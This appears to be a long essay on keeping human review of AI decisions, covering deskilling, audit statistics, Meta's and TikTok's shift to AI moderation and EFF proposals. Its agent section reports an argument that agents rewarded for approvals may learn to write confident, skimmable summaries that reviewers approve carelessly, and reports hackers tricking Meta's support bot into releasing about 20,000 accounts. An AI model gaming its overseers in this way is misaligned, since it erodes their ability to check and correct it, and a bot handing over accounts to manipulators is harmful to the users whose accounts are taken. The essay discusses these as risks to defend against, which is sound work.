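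One reply is that a reviewer doesn't need to be able to do the original task. Editors improve novels they couldn't write, and people often give up old skills without much harm. In AAMC's article, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, admits to no longer knowing how to read a map and says that's fine.

In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who is now an executive at the MetroHealth System, recalls worrying that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications. This is one surgeon's recollection, but it suggests that a profession can safely let a skill go only if the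 new method can handle its own failures. People often review AI decisions because the model can't yet do that.

Bui and Mai offer more direct evidence that answering and reviewing are different abilities, though in models, not people. Working alone, two language models, Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, each scored 803 out of 1,000 on a set of multiple-choice questions. Each then reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were correct, after reading that model's short justifications.

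| | Haiku-4-5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct when answering alone** | 803 | 803 |
| **Wrong answers corrected** | 98 of 214 | 93 of 214 |
| **Correct answers spoiled** | 122 of 786 | 66 of 786 |
| **Correct after review** | 762 | 813 |

The reviewing models corrected errors about equally often, but Haiku-4-5 changed nearly twice as many correct answers to wrong ones, which lowered the total number of correct answers. Testing the models on answering alone did not predict this. Across four such comparisons, choosing a procedure by its results after review, with no reviewer as one option, gave 79.7% accuracy on new questions, compared with 76.8% when choosing by how well models answered alone. The questions came from a set on which models tend to disagree, so the difference may be smaller on ordinary questions.

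People might differ from models in either direction. The closest human evidence in medicine is the experiment with breast screening readers. When the AI tool missed cancers, readers using it found fewer of those cancers than they had found alone. Their unaided ability did not fully carry over to working with the tool, which is another reason to test people on reviewing, even if they are excellent at the original task.

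Reviewers may still need to be able to do the original task. Both models in the table were right about 80% of the time alone, so the comparison doesn't show how a reviewer with little ability would do. In another part of the study, a small model calculated statistics from short tables and got 154 of 512 right, not far above the 128 expected from guessing among four options. The model then reviewed those answers under three sets of instructions. The first told it to do the calculation, the second to check the definition of the statistic, and the third to work row by row and check signs and units. The totals rose only to 168, 168 and 175. These are sensible instructions for checking a calculation, but they gave little help to a model that could hardly do the calculation.

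How much skill at the original task a human reviewer needs probably depends on the error. Anyone can see that a filter has confused "entrenched" with "tren", but noticing that a harassment file lacks the account's history takes some knowledge of how investigations work. Reviewers can manage without the full skill when the evidence that exposes an error is in front of them and easy to check, but they are much more likely to need it when something is missing.

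### Practising without the model

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. A moderation team could similarly give each person a few cases a day with no model output. Ten such cases, at three minutes each instead of 45 seconds, would take an extra 22.5 minutes.

If the software hides the score but still selects the evidence and offers two buttons, the moderator practises only the last part of the decision. For the harassment report, useful practice would mean starting with the woman's complaint, choosing what to look up and writing the reasons for the decision. To protect the people affected, the team could use closed cases, or compare the moderator's decision with the model's before either takes effect.

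The colonoscopy study suggests that rotation alone may not be enough to preserve skill. After they began using AI, the doctors still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it. If detection fell because of deskilling, it fell despite far more unaided work than most organisations would schedule. Repetition may not preserve a skill unless people also find out what they missed. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on clinical expertise, describes accounts of deskilling in which people lose chances to be corrected as well as chances to practise.

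Simulated cases can supply that correction because the trainer knows the answer. Airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months, and Wachter suggests building AI tools that sometimes test or coach their users instead of only giving answers. The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* reports that UC San Diego Health has invested in simulation training that doctors may use to practise procedures without AI, and that some medical schools have considered banning AI for students' first years. These precautions are reasonable, but their effect on skill is unclear. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general ways of investigating as well as responses to familiar problems.

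Employers have to provide the time for practice. Guidance from the American College of Physicians treats deskilling as an ethical risk for which physicians are responsible, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). A doctor can try to form an opinion before consulting the AI, but can't easily cut the day's appointments to make room for unaided work.

### Looking beyond the queue

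Practice won't reveal errors in cases that nobody reviews. For those, an organisation has to draw a random sample of unflagged cases and have people judge them from the evidence. If the sample contains *n* cases and the auditors find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is approximately

3 / *n*.

If a random audit of 1,000 unflagged posts finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 errors in a million posts. An audit of this size is good at finding common failures but poor at ruling out rare ones. If the rare ones are serious, the organisation can add targeted searches, such as for threats written in slang that the classifier has missed before, and keep those results separate from the random sample.

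Audits also depend on the ability to decide cases from scratch, which deskilling threatens. An auditor who learned the task from the model's outputs may pass the same bad cases that the model did. So even an organisation that needs only reviewers for its daily work has a reason to keep some people who regularly decide cases from scratch.

Reports on outcomes can fill another gap, if they cover enough cases. A clinic could send doctors their adenoma detection rates, but each doctor in the Polish study did only about 40 unaided examinations per period. At a rate of 28%, the margin of error on 40 examinations is about 14 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a six-point change in one doctor's rate. Rates for a whole team, or for one doctor over several years, would be more reliable. For rare and serious outcomes, an account of a single case can be more useful than a rate.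 If the company learned about the court order, it could give the whole file to the people who write its harassment policy.

Detecting bias against a group requires someone to compare results across cases. In the fraud example, an analyst who knew how many honest claimants each group had, and how many of them the score had flagged, could calculate and compare the share wrongly flagged in each group. An organisation that has to investigate a sample of claimants to find out who is honest would need a large sample. With 100 honest claimants from each group, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly six percentage points, too wide to detect a true gap of three. About 750 from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

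The analyst may also need information that the organisation doesn't collect, such as claimants' ethnicity, and collecting it raises privacy problems. Reviewers can help by recording their reasons in a form the analyst can count. If 40 reviewers each note once that a claimant was paid in cash, none of them has seen a pattern, but the analyst has 40 cases to investigate. The analyst then needs the authority to have the score changed, or reviewers will keep clearing the same kind of false accusation one at a time.

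## Deciding how much human review to keep

As their models improve, organisations have to decide how much human review is still worth paying for. People can check every decision, a random sample, only appealed decisions, or none. The fact-checking projection with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that people may add little to the accuracy of the best models, and large platforms are already cutting back on human review.

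Suppose a platform's model makes a million decisions about posts and gets 2% of them wrong, removing 8,000 posts it should have kept and leaving up 12,000 violations. Suppose also that reviewers who check every post, at 45 seconds each, catch 60% of the errors and wrongly override 1% of the correct decisions. Reviewers who check only a sample or the appeals can spend three minutes on each case, and suppose that is long enough to get every one right. Of 2,000 appeals, 800 come from people whose posts the model wrongly removed.

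| What people review | Hours of work | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 12,500 | 12,000 | 9,800 |
| Random sample of 5,000 | 250 | about 100 | 0 |
| 2,000 appeals | 100 | 800 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewing appeals corrects the most errors per hour, but these appeals don't address missed violations. Reviewing the sample corrects very few errors, but it measures how often the model is wrong to within about 0.4 percentage points and covers both kinds of error. Reviewing everything removes a net 2,200 errors, but it would add more errors than it removed if the model's error rate fell to 1%.

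The amount of human review can differ by type of decision. A platform might have people check every report to the police before it goes out, but only a sample of spam removals. Ending human review entirely is reasonable where mistakes do little harm and users can undo them, as when a filter hides a comment behind a "show anyway" button.

### Meta hands over half of its reviews

By spring 2025 Meta was using language models to take posts out of the review queue when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rules, according to an NPR report carried by the radio station WYSU (2025). In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that, over the next few years, more advanced AI would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, and the company would rely less on outside contractors. It said people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts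 and reports to law enforcement.

In Meta's early results, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which a person could easily see as harmless.

By June, language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories of violation by the end of 2026. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) attributes these figures to the Financial Times. The change should save billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, but Meta says its reason is quality. It says its models make 13% fewer mistakes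 than people on average and find 10% more violations.

### What the averages leave out

A 13% reduction in errors could be large or small, depending on how often people make mistakes. If they are wrong in 20% of cases, the model is wrong in 17.4%. If they are wrong in 4%, it is wrong in about 3.5%. Meta's statement doesn't give the human error rate.

An average can also hide worse service for some users. Suppose reviewers make 900 mistakes in widely spoken languages and 100 in smaller ones. If the model makes 750 and 120, it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 20% more in the smaller languages. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. For users whose language no reviewer could read, even a mediocre model may be an improvement. But the coverage figure doesn't measure accuracy, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement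 with AI* (2026), which explains how the company tests its systems, gives no error rates by language.

The figures also don't separate minor mistakes from serious ones. Removing a joke and removing evidence of a war crime could each count as one mistake.

It also matters who decides what counts as a mistake. Meta compares the AI's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before using it. If those reviewers also supply the correct answers, the test measures agreement with them, even where they are wrong. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise, 2026) reports that the 13% and 10% come from internal tests and that the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. A model could therefore do well partly by repeating the company's old mistakes.

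This problem is probably worst in languages with few qualified labellers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, cites a 2025 report that found that datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contained inaccurate and biased labels, partly because companies hired too few speakers of those languages.

Human reviewers can still reduce mistakes even if the model makes fewer overall in a fair test. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes on 1,000 posts and the model makes 87. On 200 of those posts, perhaps ones that depend on local slang, the model makes 40 mistakes and people make 25. If people review those 200 and the model handles the rest, the total falls to 72. Meta would have to break down its results by type of post to find such a group.

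The results may also be out of date. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, but it has told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. In November the company described the 13% and 10% as its latest results, although it had given the Financial Times the same figures months earlier. Newer tests may have produced the same figures, but nobody outside Meta can tell without knowing which model was tested and when.

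### Reports from inside Meta

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who described the change as a mess. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises the article. The employees spoke of "skeleton teams" and of AI that misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts it shouldn't. One tried to contact teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional and points to its test results and users' right to appeal.

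The employees can't show how common these failures are. People who handle complaints see many mistakes and few correct decisions, and some may fear for their jobs. But their accounts don't contradict Meta's averages. A model that makes fewer mistakes overall could still do worse in some languages, and its mistakes could take longer to fix because fewer people are left to fix them.

Other recent failures are weaker evidence than they seem. On 17 October 2026, during a day of protest, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes. Its administrators couldn't get back in for several hours. Meta eventually said that its network security systems had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts. If so, the language models that replaced reviewers didn't cause the mistake.

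The case does show how much harm a delay can do, since even a two-hour wait for human review would have been too long for No Kings. Meta promised review within two hours in Brazil for any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' ad accounts, after an electoral court ordered it to treat the candidates equally.

Most users get no such promise. The only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). Meta says people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Both could be true if users give up, or receive an automated refusal, before their appeal reaches a person. In the EU, the Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding such complaints by automation alone.

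### TikTok moves work to software and to other countries

TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). The percentage shows how much TikTok relies on software, but not how many of the removals were correct or how many violations stayed up.

In August 2025 TikTok announced plans that put more than 400 jobs in London at risk. It wanted to moderate content from fewer places and use more AI to do it, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). More cuts followed in Asia and Europe in 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). In Dublin, TikTok planned to create 320 posts, but its workforce there would still shrink by about 300, according to The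 Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026).

Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the software misses. The TUC, the UK's federation of trade unions, joined online safety campaigners in warning that the London cuts would put up to 30 million users at risk, including about a million children under 13. Those figures seem to cover all UK users of the app, not just those who would be harmed.

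The unions also object to moving the work abroad. They call TikTok's AI unproven and expect some of the jobs to go to badly paid workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. Sky News, in a report carried by Channel 103, understood that agency workers abroad would replace some of the London moderators. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes job losses in Ireland and Spain as a mixture of automation and relocation. To justify the relocation, however good its AI is, TikTok would need to show that the new reviewers understand British slang and local events as well as the old ones did.

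According to LBC, a committee of British MPs asked TikTok whether it had assessed the risks to users of its plan to cut human moderators, and complained that the plan contradicted the company's earlier emphasis on them. In November 2025 the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said that TikTok had "come up empty" when asked to show that users would be no less safe. That doesn't prove that the cuts did harm, but TikTok has data the MPs lack that could settle the question.

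### Fewer people watching the worst material

Ouazar lists rape, self-harm, terrorism and the sexual exploitation of children among the things moderators see. The EFF criticizes automated moderation but agrees that its main benefit is sparing people this work. The work is often poorly paid and devastating to moderators' mental health. This is a good reason to automate such reviews even where the model is only about as accurate as people.

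How much automation helps the moderators who remain depends on staffing. If 100 moderators see 10,000 disturbing videos a day, each sees 100. A model that handles 90% of the videos leaves 1,000, but if the company keeps only ten moderators, each of them still sees 100. The other ninety no longer have to watch the videos, but they have lost their jobs. To reduce the remaining ten moderators' exposure, the company would have to keep more staff than the smaller queue requires, or give them other work for part of the day.

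Some exposure will remain. The EFF points out that people who train the models face similar material, and so do auditors. But auditing 5,000 posts out of a million exposes people to only 0.5% of what they would see if they reviewed everything.

### The EFF's proposals

In July 2026 the EFF published eight recommendations for platforms and lawmakers. The most demanding is that automation should help human moderators, not replace them. At 30 seconds per video, reviewing the videos that TikTok removed in one quarter would take about 1.6 million hours, which is full-time work for roughly 3,500 moderators for that quarter. They would have to watch the worst material on the platform, and they still wouldn't see the violations that the software missed.

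Other recommendations would achieve more for less work. The EFF wants companies to audit their systems regularly for bias, with particular attention to less widely used languages, vulnerable groups and conflict zones. According to leaked documents it cites, Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". That figure predates today's language models, but a company could find out whether similar errors still occur by auditing each language separately.

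The EFF also wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly, after letting users explain the context. By the earlier calculation, this corrects errors with little effort. The EFF wants companies to disclose when they use automation, assess its effects on human rights, and hold outside contractors to the same standards.

The last two recommendations are that governments should not dictate how platforms design their systems and should not pass laws that in effect require automated moderation. For example, a law that gave platforms an hour to remove illegal posts might leave them no time for human review.

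### When an agent takes hundreds of steps

A moderation model makes one decision about a post, but an AI agent may take hundreds of small actions to finish one task. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, a task with 200 actions has about an 18% chance of at least one harmful action. Someone who runs ten such tasks a day would spend almost three hours approving every action, at five seconds each.

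Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how the user's role shrinks. Users start by giving the agent a goal, and then have to judge each request for permission while keeping track of the agent's plan and what it has already done. Most requests are routine, so users approve more and more of them without reading closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Eventually they only approve requests, and may no longer know enough about the work to step in when something goes wrong.

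Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, agents may learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which reviewers are more likely to approve carelessly. The argument is plausible, and something similar happens when reviewers' missed errors become training labels. But the paper doesn't measure such a loop in a working system, and its broader claim that overseeing AI erodes the skills oversight requires goes further than the evidence on deskilling.

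Many of their proposals reduce the number of requests or make each one easier to judge:

- set limits within which the agent can act without asking
- require explicit approval for actions with serious consequences
- let the agent finish a unit of work, then show all the changes together
- have software check whatever doesn't need human judgement

If only a tenth of the actions need approval, the person in the example can spend 50 seconds on each of those in the same three hours. But several harmless-looking actions that don't need approval can do damage together. Reviewing finished batches helps, as long as someone can still undo the work.

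Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in the agent's work, watching for approvals that get faster as tasks get harder, and comparing the agent's summaries with its raw logs. They recommend that organisations give reviewers breaks and regular practice without AI, and not assign anyone to approve work they benefit from. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measures instead of checking well. They have not tested the proposals together.

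One objection to keeping human oversight is that better-aligned agents will make it unnecessary. One reply is that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that approvals from tired users are a poor way to train them. If agents do make fewer harmful mistakes, less review will be justified, as with any other model. An organisation would need evidence of that improvement from independent audits, not just a high approval rate.

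An attack on Instagram shows the risk of giving an agent too much freedom. In its March announcement, Meta had promoted an AI support assistant that could reset passwords and was starting to help people who were locked out. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that hackers later tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 accounts. (The 90% in the title is a target for review tasks, not for staff.) Hackers can fool human support staff too, but a trick that works on a bot can work thousands of times before anyone notices. Meta might have contained the damage without reviewing every request if it had limited how many accounts the bot could hand over in an hour and had a person check any beyond that limit.

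### What to measure before cutting review

Meta says that it puts an AI system in charge only after it has consistently outperformed the existing process in all of the company's tests. That is a sensible rule, but how much it protects users depends on the tests. An organisation that wants to cut review should at least do the following:

1. Run the model on live cases without letting it act, as Google did with user reports, and include cases that nobody flagged. Compare the model alone, people alone and the two together.
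2. Get the correct answers from people who know the language and the policy, haven't seen either decision, and didn't supply the model's training labels.
3. Count wrongful removals and missed violations separately, by language and by seriousness.
4. Measure how long a wrong decision stands before someone reverses it, and what harm it does in the meantime.
5. Write down in advance which results would stop the cut, so that a good average can't excuse a bad result in one language.

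A large company can afford to test 400 cases in each of 80 languages, which would take 1,600 hours at three minutes a case. In a language where the model was wrong 15% of the time, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to find a language in which the model fails badly, but not to detect small differences.

### What to keep measuring afterwards

The same checks have to continue because slang, policies and offenders' tactics change. An organisation that audits 500 random automated decisions a week needs about eight weeks of audits after the cut, and an equally large sample from before it, to reliably detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%. Detecting the same rise separately in each of ten equally common languages would take about a year and a half. The organisation can shorten the wait for the languages it has most reason to worry about by auditing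 more cases from them.

A new model needs its own test, even if it scores higher on general benchmarks. When Meta replaces Gemini with Muse Spark, Gemini's test results no longer show how often the system is wrong.

It also helps to leave a small random share of cases under the old review process for several months. If complaints rise equally in both groups, something other than the cut in review, such as an election, is probably the cause. If they rise only among the automated cases, the organisation has good evidence that the cut caused the rise. This doesn't work for harms that spread between users, since a scam that gets through in one group can reach people in the other.

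These checks help little if nobody can act on the results. Auditors have to be able to decide cases unaided, and escalated cases need a team to handle them. When an audit finds that the model is failing in one category, the organisation needs enough reviewers to return that category to human review. If it dismissed them when the model took over, hiring and training replacements could take months. It could instead keep the reviewers at first, give them more time for each remaining case, and cut jobs only after several months of good audit results.
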